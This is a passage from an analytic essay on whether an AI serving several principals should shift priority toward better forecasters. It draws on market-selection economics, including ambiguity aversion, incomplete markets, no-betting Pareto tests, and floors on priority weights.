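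### Principals who won't name a probability

Some people don't have a single forecast. They think the odds are unknown, and they dislike unknown odds more than known risks. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Dindo lists it among the things that can make selection fail in complete markets, citing a 2015 study by Ani Guerdjikova and Emanuela Sciubba.

Suppose Noor joins the farm. She thinks the chance of a wet spring is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and she judges every plan by its worst case in that range. If the harvest never varies and the neighbour has set the price at 0.6, Noor doesn't bet, because wet claims lose on average if the chance is 0.5 and dry claims do if it is 0.7. She takes the same number of crates every year and keeps her share forever, although she never learns the true chance and has no influence on the price.

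Noor does worse if wet springs bring bigger harvests. Anybody who owns a share of the farm then gains from wet weather, so her worst case is 0.5. She pays the neighbour to take on some of that risk, much as Ruth would, and if her preferences are otherwise ordinary, her share of the wealth shrinks every year.

This may be the most likely departure from the theorem's assumptions among an AI's principals, since few people could assign a single probability to each thing the AI might observe. It also leaves the AI without a single P by which to multiply Noor's weight. If the AI made her pick a number, she would start betting on it and could lose a share she would have kept by refusing.

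### Overconfident traders

The overconfident traders in the 1991 paper by De Long and his colleagues underestimate how much returns vary, so they take more risk than they mean to. If they are naturally more cautious than a Kelly bettor, the extra risk brings them closer to the Kelly rule, and they grow richer than accurate traders with the same attitude to risk.

Suppose shares earn 4% a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, and two traders both have a γ of 3. The accurate one puts 33% of his wealth into shares. The overconfident one thinks the standard deviation is 16% and puts in 52%. Putting in 100% would maximise growth. The overconfident trader's wealth grows about 0.4 percentage points a year faster, before accounting for any difference in spending.

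Blume and Easley fairly object that the model takes prices as given, but the accurate trader in this example still loses when the traders set prices. If shares are the only wealth, the extra return on them adjusts until whoever owns nearly everything is willing to hold them all.

| Who sets the price | Extra return on shares | Accurate trader's growth above the safe return | Overconfident trader's growth above the safe return |
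|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Accurate trader | 12% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Overconfident trader | 7.7% | 4.1% | 5.7% |

The overconfident trader also spends more, because he thinks his prospects are better than they are. With ordinary expected utility, the extra spending costs him roughly 0.3, 2.3 and 0.9 percentage points a year in the three cases, so he stays ahead in all of them.

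He stays ahead because the two traders can only choose between shares and the safe asset, so they can't bet on their disagreement about how large the swings will be. If they could, the overconfident trader would sell claims that pay out in years of extreme returns too cheaply. His relative entropy is about 0.058 a year, nearly three times Ruth's relative entropy per spring, so in a complete market his consumption would fall behind by about 1.9% a year.

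If an AI managed separate accounts for many small clients, those clients would be in much the same position as De Long's traders. They can't move prices, and the AI would buy shares for each of them according to their own beliefs, so some of the richest might be people whose overconfidence made up for their caution. An AI that divides one pot between its principals under a Pareto optimal plan is different because it can include the missing bet in the plan.

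## What if the necessary bets cannot be made?

In De Long's model, the accurate trader never took the overconfident one's money because the market offered no bet on how widely returns would vary. Similarly, if Omar can only lend money at a fixed rate of interest, the neighbour owes him the same amount after a wet spring as after a dry one, and Omar's bad forecasts cost him very little. Coury and Sciubba (2009) state in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that an accurate trader can accumulate wealth at another's expense only if some market lets them bet on whatever they disagree about. Without that market, selection may stop or may favour the less accurate trader.

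### An optimist who saves more

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper includes an example in which the less accurate trader ends up with the wealth, and their 2008 survey gives a simpler version. Two traders, here called Clara and Hugh, can buy a single asset from a third trader. Clara knows that it returns twice what she pays. Hugh is certain that it returns three times what he pays, and he never notices his mistake.

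Both have a risk aversion coefficient of 1/2 and a discount factor of about 0.35, so each saves a fraction of wealth equal to the expected return divided by 8. Clara saves 2/8 and Hugh saves 3/8. The asset then pays both of them twice their savings, so Clara's wealth halves each period and Hugh's falls by a quarter. After ten periods, Clara has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

Hugh's mistake helps him because it makes him save. That effect depends on the coefficient, which made no difference to survival when people could bet on anything. In the table, the returns stay the same and only the coefficient changes.

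| Risk aversion coefficient of both | Clara saves | Hugh saves | Who gains on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 37.5% | Hugh |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | Nobody |
| 2 | 42% | 34% | Clara |

Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, since they chose the returns and then worked out incomes that would produce them. Their point is that Clara can't bet against Hugh. If she could sell him claims that pay only when the asset returns three times its price, she would collect his money every period. (Hugh's absolute certainty makes such a market awkward to model, so the 2006 version lets both traders give some probability to each outcome.)

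An AI that kept separate accounts instead of following one Pareto optimal plan could reproduce this. Suppose it gives Clara and Hugh an equal number of hours of its time, and any hour they don't use this month becomes two hours next month. Hugh thinks it becomes three, so he saves more hours than Clara, and eventually most of the AI's time goes to him.

De Long and his colleagues also argued that inaccurate traders could survive as a group. Each would probably do badly, but a lucky few might keep the group rich. Blume and Easley test this with traders who each bet on their own coin and can't trade with one another. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and pays even money, and everyone has logarithmic utility. Before spending, traders who believe the probability is 0.8 gain 12% a toss on average, compared with 4% for traders who know it is 0.6. But the typical trader who believes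 0.8 loses 8% a toss, while the typical accurate trader gains 2%. The higher average comes entirely from rare winning streaks. An infinite group would always contain enough of those streaks, but a finite group eventually runs out of them, and the accurate traders then own nearly everything.

### Who survives when some bets are missing

Coury and Sciubba study a market in which people can trade a riskless bond and perhaps other one-year securities, but fewer securities than there are possible states of the world. Suppose springs can be wet, mild or dry, with true chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people can trade only the bond and a claim on a wet spring. Omar thinks the chances are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If he consumes the same amount after mild springs as after dry ones, he makes the same choices he would make if he knew the truth, so his mistake loses him no money. Coury and Sciubba prove that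 for anyone who survives in such a market, some wrong beliefs would have led her to make the same choices and survive.

They also show that a trader can survive while being both wrong and less patient than an accurate rival. We can build a case on the farm. Ruth and the neighbour each harvest 60 crates after a wet spring and 40 after a dry one, both have logarithmic utility, and they can trade only a bond that pays one crate next year. The neighbour values the bond in proportion to

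0.95 × (0.6/60 + 0.4/40) = 0.0190

Ruth, who thinks half of all springs are dry, values it in proportion to

β × (0.5/60 + 0.5/40) = β × 0.0208

If her discount factor β is 0.912, the two values are equal. Her fear of dry springs makes her want to save, her impatience makes her want to spend, and the two effects cancel. Neither she nor her neighbour wants to lend or borrow, so both keep their own harvest forever. In a complete market, her survival index would be −0.112 and the neighbour's would be −0.051, so she would vanish. Her beliefs also affect the interest rate, because she would want to borrow if she learned the truth.

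This balance is delicate, and Coury and Sciubba's proof also relies on two traders with identical incomes who never trade. But if Ruth were as patient as the neighbour, she would value the bond about 4% more than the neighbour does. She would lend, and at least at first her mistake about the weather would make her richer.

According to Guerdjikova and Quiggin's *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (2019), a 2014 study by Timothy Cogley, Thomas Sargent and Viktor Tsyrennikov shows that in a growing economy with a bond, people who learn by Bayes' rule need not vanish when others already know the truth. With complete markets and a bounded total, a learner who has to estimate even one number does vanish, though slowly.

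Missing markets can also ruin somebody who has made no mistake. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2010), in *Consumption dynamics in general equilibrium*, study two people who consume a single good and trade one asset, a promise from one of them to the other. They give an example in which a person with correct beliefs and slightly more patience vanishes. They also prove that if the market stays effectively incomplete forever, the two can't both keep a decent share. Either one of them vanishes, or each comes arbitrarily close to nothing again and again. Blume and Easley's survey adds that beliefs don't determine which of the two loses. (Coury and Sciubba argue that their own economy, where both survive, doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions.)

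This might happen through debt. When Ruth's harvest fails and her neighbour's doesn't, she has no insurance to collect, so she has to borrow. If her luck doesn't turn, the debt keeps growing, no matter which of them forecasts the weather better.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin let the missing markets differ from person to person. They point out that some institutions may buy only certain classes of asset, and cite an estimate that only half of households take part in the stock market. In their main model, all trading happens at the start. Suppose anyone can bet on whether a spring is wet or dry, but only Omar and a few others can bet on how heavy the rain will be. To survive, Omar needs a survival index at least as high as those of people who can trade everything he can and more. An accurate forecaster who can't bet on how heavy the rain will be can't win Omar's money in that market. Accurate people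 who are equally patient survive however restricted they are, so the restrictions mainly help inaccurate people survive.

People lose that protection when they gain access to a new market. Guerdjikova and Quiggin give the example of a pension scheme that starts letting its members choose their own investments. A member with new choices almost surely vanishes unless her beliefs about them are at least as accurate as those of the people already trading there, and if one of those people knows the truth, learning by Bayes' rule isn't enough. Limiting the bets an AI makes for its principals could protect them in the same way. If Ruth has authorised the AI to act on her views about the weather but not on her views about wheat prices, her mistakes about prices can't reduce her priority.

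### People who know different things

So far, Ruth and Omar have disagreed while seeing all the same evidence. People also disagree because one has seen something the other hasn't, and then a bet can reveal what that person knows. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, ask who survives in that case. Before each harvest, a signal shows whether a good harvest has become more or less likely. Some traders see it, and the others try to infer it from prices. All these traders are rational, know the true probabilities and have logarithmic utility. The model also includes a "noise trader" with random beliefs who always holds a fixed share of the wealth, because otherwise prices would eventually reveal every signal.

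Suppose Grace and Leo see the signal together 98% of the time, Grace sees it alone 1% of the time, and Petra sees it alone the other 1%. With little noise, prices eventually reveal everything and all three survive. With an intermediate amount of noise, Leo vanishes and Petra survives, although he sees the signal 98 times as often as she does.

This happens because a trader's trades reveal what she knows only when she is rich enough. Without Petra, Grace would grow rich, prices would reveal her signals, and Leo would stop falling behind her. But when Petra is in the market and Grace is rich, Petra can read Grace's signals from the price, while Grace can't read Petra's. Grace therefore loses wealth until her trades no longer reveal her signals, and Leo then falls behind her every time she alone sees the signal. Petra always recovers because nobody else sees what she sees.

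When there is a lot of noise, prices often don't reveal the signal even if a rich trader has seen it, and who ends up with the wealth depends on how often each trader sees it. If Leo saw it half the time with Grace and the other half with Petra, he could end up with everything, even though he never knew anything that nobody else knew. Mailath and Sandroni present these results as examples because they don't know whether the results hold without logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley's survey also cites a 2005 paper by Sciubba in which informed traders have to pay for their information and uninformed traders don't vanish.

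Critch assumes that no such private information is left, although he says in a footnote that any persistent disagreement the machine can't mediate would be enough. Without an assumption like this, the rule may not reward knowledge. Suppose Ruth has an instrument that tells her each winter whether the chance of a wet spring is 0.9 or 0.3, with each reading equally common. If the AI never sees the readings, it can only score her on the average, 0.6, so she gains nothing on the neighbour, who also forecasts 0.6. If she reports each reading and the neighbour ignores it, she is typically 99 to 1 ahead after about 22 springs. If the neighbour believes her reports, they make the same forecasts and their weights don't change, although Ruth supplied all the information.

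Private information can also shift weight to someone who isn't a better forecaster. Suppose Omar has secretly tried the new fertiliser and knows it works. He asks the AI to test it and states a probability of 0.99, while Ruth says 0.5. When the test succeeds, his weight relative to hers nearly doubles. Ruth would have given a different probability if she had known why he wanted the test. A cautious principal might refuse any bet the other side proposes, but that would also stop weight from shifting when the disagreement is honest.

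### Events the AI never sees

Ruth and Omar may disagree about whether irrigation will ruin the groundwater a century after their agreement ends. If they agree on what the AI will observe until then, that disagreement never shifts any weight between them. They might also disagree about the weather when the AI can observe it only poorly. In the table, the AI's evidence varies and the three people's forecasts are the usual ones.

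| What the AI observes | Neighbour leads Omar 99 to 1 | Neighbour leads Ruth 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The weather each spring | After 44 springs | After 228 springs |
| Only the river level, which matches the weather 70% of the time | After about 350 | After about 1,430 |
| Nothing that depends on the weather | Never | Never |
| A rain gauge that freezes in half of all dry springs | Never; Omar leads the neighbour 99 to 1 after about 135 | After about 70 |

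A noisy observation slows the shift because it brings everyone's forecasts closer together. Omar's 0.8 chance of a wet spring becomes a 0.62 chance of a high river, and the neighbour's 0.6 becomes 0.54, so it takes longer to learn from the river whose forecast is more accurate.

The frozen gauge is worse because it shifts the weight to Omar. It misses half of the dry springs, so 75% of the springs it records are wet, and Omar's 0.8 fits that record better than the true 0.6 does. This assumes that everyone thinks the gauge fails at random. If they knew how it failed, they would treat a missing reading as evidence of a dry spring, and the neighbour would win again. Many real records have gaps like this. An AI that hears from customers mostly when something has gone wrong would favour whichever principal expected the most complaints, unless the principals' models accounted for the customers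 who stay silent.

### Actions that don't come in degrees

The AI may know exactly who has forecast better but be unable to act on it gradually. Suppose the farm has one harvester and a short harvest. If the two owners share the harvester, each brings in 90% of their crop. If one owner has it all season, that owner brings in all of their own crop and the other loses theirs. If each owner's utility is proportional to their crop, with a full crop worth 100, giving one owner the harvester raises that owner's utility by 10 and lowers the other's by 90. The AI therefore has them share it until one owner's weight is more than nine times the other's.

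If the neighbour took over Ruth's half, the coarse choice would typically delay any loss to Omar for 21 springs, and then he would lose his whole crop in a single year. If Ruth and Omar both learn from the weather, as in the earlier example where Omar's share of the weight settles at about 28%, the ratio of her weight to his stops at about 2.6 to 1. The choice is too coarse for that shift to have any effect, so they share the harvester forever.

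Critch's theorem allows a coin toss at the start to choose between whole plans, which can help when something can't be divided. It doesn't help with the harvester, because tossing a coin for it is worth 50 to each owner and sharing it is worth 90.

### The right to leave

An owner who is losing might leave the agreement early and buy a separate machine. This limits what the owners can bet, because a person can't credibly stake something she can take back after losing.

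Take the cake again, and suppose that the robot can cut it into quarters, with a quarter worth 13 and three quarters worth 25. If the loser can walk off with half the cake once its colour is known, there is nothing to bet with. If the loser can take only a quarter, the best the robot can offer is three quarters to the winner, and the bet is worth

0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 13 = 23.8

to each of them. That is better than the 20 they get from sharing, but worse than the 27 from betting the whole cake.

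On the farm, suppose either owner may leave at any time and take a quarter of every future harvest. Omar won't leave as soon as his share drops below a quarter, because he still expects wet springs to raise it again. By a rough calculation, with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, he stays until his share is down to about 5%, which typically takes about 35 springs against Ruth. From then on, the AI has to stop reducing his share to keep him from leaving, so Omar survives. The 2018 frozen-lake experiment, in which one losing principal stayed hopeful until late in the run, suggests that people may reach this point without much warning.

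The right to leave therefore stops the shift partway but doesn't reverse it. It protects confident people least, because the surer Omar is of his forecast, the more he will lose before he leaves. The owners might still want the limit, and *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which restricting trade is desirable. Collateral requirements are a closely related limit, which prevents people from borrowing more than they can back with assets. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulates an economy with this limit and finds that people without rational expectations survive. But his traders also have the kind of preferences that Borovička studied, which can keep inaccurate people in the market by themselves, so the borrowing limit may not be the only reason they survive.

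## Should forecasting accuracy decide whose interests an AI serves?

Accuracy should decide whose forecasts the AI relies on. Whether it should also decide whose interests the AI serves depends on how much an agreement counts when the parties expect to benefit from it for opposite reasons. Every principal favors the agreement when signing it, but several economists who have studied agreements like this doubt that this is enough to justify it.

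### The case for letting the weights shift

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting on the colour of their cake and 20 from sharing it. A robot that refuses the bet leaves both worse off by their own judgement, and neither asked to be protected from it. In Critch's words, principals who won't accept shifting priorities "leave Pareto improvements on the table".

People's expectations may also decide whether they share an AI at all, because they will compare the shared system with a separate one of their own. Critch and Russell imagine a family sharing a team of robots instead of buying one each, or several companies or nations sharing one security system. If two nations would otherwise race to build rival systems, refusing them a bet they both want could lead to that race and do far more harm than losing some cake.

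The rule doesn't require accuracy to be a virtue. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The winner gets the money because the loser staked it, not because knowing the date makes a person more deserving.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The chance of a red cake can't be both 90% and 10%, so at least one of the two is mistaken, and they agree only because of that mistake.

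Blume and colleagues illustrate this with the pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Suppose half the town wants more business and thinks that renovating the mall will bring crowds of tourists. The other half wants a more pleasant mall that is no busier, and thinks the renovation will achieve that. Everyone supports the renovation. If the town has discussed it thoroughly, everyone knows that half of them will be unhappy with the result, and they disagree only about which half. The economist Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

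The problem gets worse with more groups. Twenty groups might all support a plan that everybody knows will hurt nineteen of them, if each is sure it will be the exception. This could easily happen with an AI that has twenty principals, since each may expect to forecast better than the rest and gain most of the weight in the AI's priorities.

Blume and colleagues also prove that if people disagree, a plan that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto optimal by any single set of beliefs, including the true one. In the cake example, if Alice is exactly right that the chance of red is 90%, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour and hold a lottery, giving Alice the whole cake with a chance of 70% and cutting it in half otherwise. Alice would still expect 27 (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20), and Bob would expect 6. The lottery does better because it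 sometimes cuts the cake in half, and two halves are worth 40 in total while a whole cake is worth 30.

If people are equally patient and a plan is optimal by the true probabilities, nobody who starts with a positive share sees it tend to zero. So any plan under which Omar's share tends to zero is wasteful by the true probabilities, even though he agreed to it.

This doesn't tell us which plan to use instead. Blume and colleagues work through a case that fits Ida and Max, who put the chance of a wet spring at 0.4 and 0.6. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, a one-year bet gives 60% of the harvest to whoever thought the actual weather was more likely. An even split is better for both of them only if the true chance is between 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, one of them gains from the bet, and the AI's designer has no special knowledge of the true chance.

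### Two tests for telling bets from other trades

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, start from two trades that can be described by the same equations. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps her banana for an apple from a person who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3. But nobody would try to talk the fruit traders out of their swap, because neither of them can be wrong about what they like.

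They want to allow some trade between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks its chance of success is 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 0.3, but he invests the $1 million in return for half of the profit and expects to gain about $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they shared Agnes's belief, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

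So they propose a stricter version of Pareto improvement with two conditions. Everyone the change affects must prefer it by their own beliefs, and there must be a single belief under which they would all prefer it. That belief doesn't have to be true, and nobody has to hold it.

The cake bet fails the second condition. If the chance of red is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. Both values must exceed 20, the value of sharing, so p would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that no shared belief can support a change if, for some fixed weights, the new plan's weighted sum of utilities is no higher than the old plan's in any state of the world. With equal weights, the bet's weighted sum is 15 whichever colour the cake is, and the sum for sharing is 20.

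The other test comes from Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong. As Blume and colleagues describe it, one plan is better in a belief-neutral sense if it is better for everyone under every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs are the ones people hold and all mixtures of them. In the cake example, they put the chance of red anywhere from 10% to 90%. None of these beliefs makes the bet better than sharing for both people, but sharing isn't better for both under all of them either, because Alice does better with the bet if the chance of red is above 2/3.

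Few plans can be ranked this way, so Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong also compare weighted sums of people's utilities. With equal weights, sharing has the higher sum under every belief, 40 to 30. It still has the higher sum under every reasonable belief as long as Alice's fixed weight is between about 29% and 71%.

| Change | By their own beliefs | No-betting test | Belief-neutral test |
|---|---|---|---|
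| From sharing to the bet | Both gain (20 to 27) | Fails | Fails |
| From a coin toss for the whole cake to sharing | Both gain (15 to 20) | Passes | Passes |
| From no cake at all to the bet | Both gain (0 to 27) | Passes | Passes |

The last row matters for Critch's larger partnerships. If the alternative to a shared AI is a ruinous race, a plan with shifting weights can pass both tests, because there may well be a belief under which both nations would prefer it to the race. But a shared AI with fixed weights would also avoid the race, and a change from fixed to shifting weights may not pass both tests.

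A plan that includes a bet can also pass the no-betting test because of the starting point it is compared with. Suppose Omar's land yields 40 crates after a wet spring and 60 after a dry one, and Ruth's land yields the reverse. Under one plan, Omar gets 54 crates after a wet spring and 44 after a dry one, and Ruth gets the rest. If both have logarithmic utility, this plan passes the test when compared with everyone keeping their own harvest, because both would prefer it if they put the chance of a wet spring at 0.55. It fails when compared with an even split. The plan combines a bet with insurance that both need, and when the starting point is their own harvests, the insurance is valuable enough for the whole plan to pass.

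The second condition of the no-betting test is practical for an AI because checking it requires people's utilities but not their beliefs. It also lets the AI plant thirsty seed for Omar if the seed affects nobody else, since his own belief is then enough to justify it. So the test rules out moving priority between people who disagree, but allows using each person's beliefs for that person's own affairs.

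### When restricting bets helps

Blume and colleagues don't find either test particularly compelling, and they compare market rules by their worst case instead. For each rule, they consider every combination of beliefs people might hold and every probability that might be the true one. In each case, they use the true probability to calculate each person's expected utility and note the lowest. They score the rule by the lowest of these figures across all cases, and the best rule is the one with the highest score.

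They apply this to a simulated economy of two people with a fixed total income. Each year one of them, chosen at random, gets two thirds and the other gets one third, so both have a good reason to insure. Both have a discount factor of 0.96 and a risk aversion coefficient of 2. The true chance of each outcome is 0.5. If one person believes that one outcome has a chance of 0.55, his consumption falls on average from 49% of the total to 43% over a century. Compared with a world where both know the true chance, this is as bad for him as permanently losing 6.45% of his consumption. Throughout, he thinks he has been unlucky and expects to prosper.

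The table gives the worst cases when people may hold any belief from 0.45 to 0.55. It converts the utilities reported in the paper into the steady share of total income that would be equally good.

| What people can trade | Worst case if the true chance is 0.5 | Worst case if it may be anything from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Any bet | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| Any bet, with debts limited to two years' average income | 48.0% | 47.1% |
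| Any bet, with a tax on transactions and a looser debt limit | 48.1% | 44.8% |
| Only a riskless bond | 49.7% | 48.0% |

(In the last column one person is poorer on average whatever the rules are, which accounts for part of the fall.)

The bond market does best, even though it offers no direct insurance, because people can still save in good years and borrow in bad ones but cannot bet on their disagreement. A debt limit caps a person's losses, while the tax only slows them and also slows any recovery. The best debt limit in the example is 36% of a year's income, just above the 33% that people with correct beliefs would borrow to insure themselves.

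Restrictions help most when people may disagree widely and care a lot about the distant future. If everyone's beliefs are certain to lie between 0.49 and 0.51, unrestricted betting is better, because the insurance it provides is worth more than the small losses from bets. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bond market's worst case is better by the equivalent of 31% of consumption.

A worst-case criterion is bound to favour caution, and Blume and colleagues call their magnitudes illustrative. When they instead compare which market is better for both people by the true odds, there is no clear winner for more than half of the combinations of beliefs, because one person gains and the other loses. Their model also assumes that restrictions never reduce the total to be shared, which they consider its most important limitation. Even so, the simulated losses come from errors of 0.05 and one bet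 a year, and an AI that settled a bet every day would produce them much faster.

### Whose business is a mistaken belief?

One reply is that people's beliefs are their own, just as their tastes are. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices. On one view of his theory, the probabilities are only part of a description of her preferences, so it makes no sense to call them mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but answer that people don't treat beliefs this way. Somebody thinking of retiring to Greenland might ask an expert how warm it will be in twenty years, but not whether she likes the cold.

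We also can't always tell from people's choices whether they differ in their beliefs or their tastes. Blume and colleagues point out that Savage's method identifies a person's beliefs only if we assume that she values things equally whatever happens. Suppose Alice thinks red and green are equally likely but enjoys red cake nine times as much as green. She would make the same choices as someone who is 90% sure of red and doesn't care about the colour. If Bob's tastes are the opposite, their bet is a sensible trade, like the apple for the banana. An AI that inferred its principals' beliefs from their behaviour couldn't tell the difference without asking them.

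Another reply is that people's beliefs can be wrong, but the robot's designer may have no right to correct them. Alice and Bob understand the bet and know they disagree, and the designer knows no more about the cake than they do. People often bet on horses and elections, and few would say that a bookmaker wrongs them by paying out as agreed.

But the no-betting test only rejects an argument for the bet and doesn't forbid the bet itself. Sharing doesn't beat the bet under the test either, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. If they already have a robot that bets, the test gives no reason to change it. Gilboa made a similar point about financial markets in a 2015 interview with Global Network for Advanced Management, saying that the paper was meant to raise reasons for rethinking the usual analysis. The paper offers no practical advice on regulation.

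The test may also be too strict for people like Noor, who won't name a single probability. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that requiring one shared set of probabilities may be too narrow when people aren't Bayesian.

Respect for people's judgement seems to me to justify small bets more easily than large ones, because someone who loses a cake can learn from it and bet differently next time. That isn't possible for someone who has lost nearly all her priority with a powerful AI, and the people most confident that they won't lose their priority are the most likely to lose it.

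### Do better forecasters' interests matter more?

If Alice and Bob hadn't agreed to anything, it's hard to see what would justify the AI's designer giving more priority to the better forecaster.

Critch discusses one possible justification, which treats the weights as probabilities about what is right. Desai and colleagues likewise describe the weights as the AI's belief about which utility function is "correct". If the weights were literally such probabilities, five springs of rainfall would be evidence about whether orchards matter more than wheat.

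Critch calls this reading "a bit unnatural" and notes that people often consider it a type error to mix facts with claims about what someone ought to do. The hidden coin in his proof links the two even if Ruth and Omar keep their beliefs and goals completely separate.

Swapping the goals shows that the link is arbitrary. If Ruth kept her forecast but cared about wheat, and Omar kept his but cared about the orchard, the same five springs would move priority towards wheat instead. Which one the rain favours depends on which forecaster happens to care about it, so the rain isn't evidence about the orchard or the wheat.

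Forecasting skill could be relevant when a person's goals rest on facts. Perhaps Omar wants wheat because he thinks it feeds more people than apples do. If he is often wrong about farming, the AI has some reason to doubt that claim and should check how many people each crop feeds. But it has no reason to care less about the people Omar wants to feed.

Rewarding accuracy also favours those who can afford better data. A company with its own weather stations would gain priority over a family without them whenever better data improves the forecast. A child who lives on the farm has interests but makes no forecasts, so somebody would have to state beliefs on her behalf, and she would lose priority whenever that person was wrong. She never agreed to a bet, so the best argument for the shifting rule doesn't apply to her.

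### Fixed weights, floors and talking first

An AI could instead combine everyone's forecasts into one and give each person's interests a fixed weight. Economists have known since at least 1979 that a group can't combine its members' beliefs and utilities in this way and still respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler proposed a way around this in 2004. If society has to respect unanimity only where people's beliefs agree, it should average beliefs and utilities separately.

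This lets the AI keep separate numbers for how much it trusts each forecaster and how much each person's interests count. It updates the first with the evidence, as in Bayes' rule, and keeps the second fixed. After enough springs, the AI would plan with the neighbour's forecast but still serve Ruth and Omar as much as before.

The principals give up control over the beliefs that the AI uses for them. Suppose Ida, who forecasts 0.4, and Omar, who forecasts 0.8, own the farm, and the AI plans with their average of 0.6. It would plant hardy seed in Omar's field, where he expects thirsty seed to yield 1.4 tonnes more. The average is right in this example, but Omar has no reason to think so. The AI could use his beliefs for his own field and pooled beliefs for decisions that affect both owners, but many farm decisions do.

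A floor lets the weights shift but limits how far anybody can fall. Its effect depends on what it applies to. After one cake, the loser has exactly 10% of the priority weight, so a 10% floor on the weights changes nothing and the loser still gets no cake. The robot gives one person the whole cake only when that person's weight is more than twice the other's, so the floor would have to be at least a third to change how the cake is divided. With a floor above a third, the robot always shares the cake.

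A floor of 10% on the cake itself does help. Suppose the robot can cut anywhere, and fit a smooth curve to the values of 20 for half and 30 for the whole. A tenth is then worth about 7.8 and nine tenths about 28.2, so each person expects

0.9 × 28.2 + 0.1 × 7.8 = 26.2

The floor costs each of them about 0.8 beforehand, out of the 7 they hoped to gain by betting. The table compares this with what each would get on average if both were wrong and the colour was really a coin toss. (On this curve a quarter of the cake is worth 13.3 and three quarters 25.4, slightly more than the round numbers used earlier.)

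| Plan | Each person expects beforehand | Each person's average if red and green are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights, no floor | 27 | 15 |
| 10% floor on the weights | 27 | 15 |
| 10% floor on the cake | 26.2 | 18 |
| 25% floor on the cake | 24.2 | 19 |
| Fixed equal weights, pooled beliefs | 20 | 20 |

On a farm that runs for years, the AI also has to decide how to treat the record of past forecasts. If both owners have logarithmic utility, Omar's share falls to 10% after about 26 typical springs. If the AI resets his weight to 10% whenever it drops below that, a single wet spring lifts his share to 15%, and Ruth loses part of the share she gained earlier. If the AI keeps the true record and only tops up his crates to 10%, then after 50 typical springs he would need about five wet springs in a row to rise above that floor. Keeping the true record is Pareto optimal among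 plans that guarantee each owner a tenth, because every year the division stays as close to the unrestricted one as the guarantee allows.

With many principals, a floor has to be small, since twenty people can't each have a guaranteed 10%. A cap of, say, 50% on any one person's share would stop a single winner from taking everything. The AI could also cap how far one observation moves the weights. Like the transaction tax, this would slow losses without limiting their total size.

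The principals could also try to resolve their disagreement before they sign. The cake bet appeals to both people only if each is more than two thirds sure of their colour, so they will share if talking lowers either one's confidence below that. But someone with good information has a reason to keep quiet. If Alice has seen the baker's order and knows the cake is red, she gets 30 by saying nothing and 20 by telling Bob.

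Alice wouldn't gain much by trading her news for more weight in the robot's priorities, since the robot cuts the cake in half at any weight between a third and two thirds, and Bob is too sure of green to give up weight for the news. Critch suggests that each person could state how her beliefs would change in response to the other's, and that the AI could then look for a pair of beliefs that neither person would change further. There may be several such pairs and no obvious way to choose between them. A simpler rule would require principals to disclose what they know before they agree on a plan, but nations may have secrets they value more than a good agreement.

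None of these plans removes the incentive to misstate beliefs, and pooling adds another, since Omar could claim 0.95 to pull the average towards 0.8. Talking also can't settle every disagreement. In the Ithaca example, the two halves of the town still expected different things from the mall after holding public meetings and reading the editorials.
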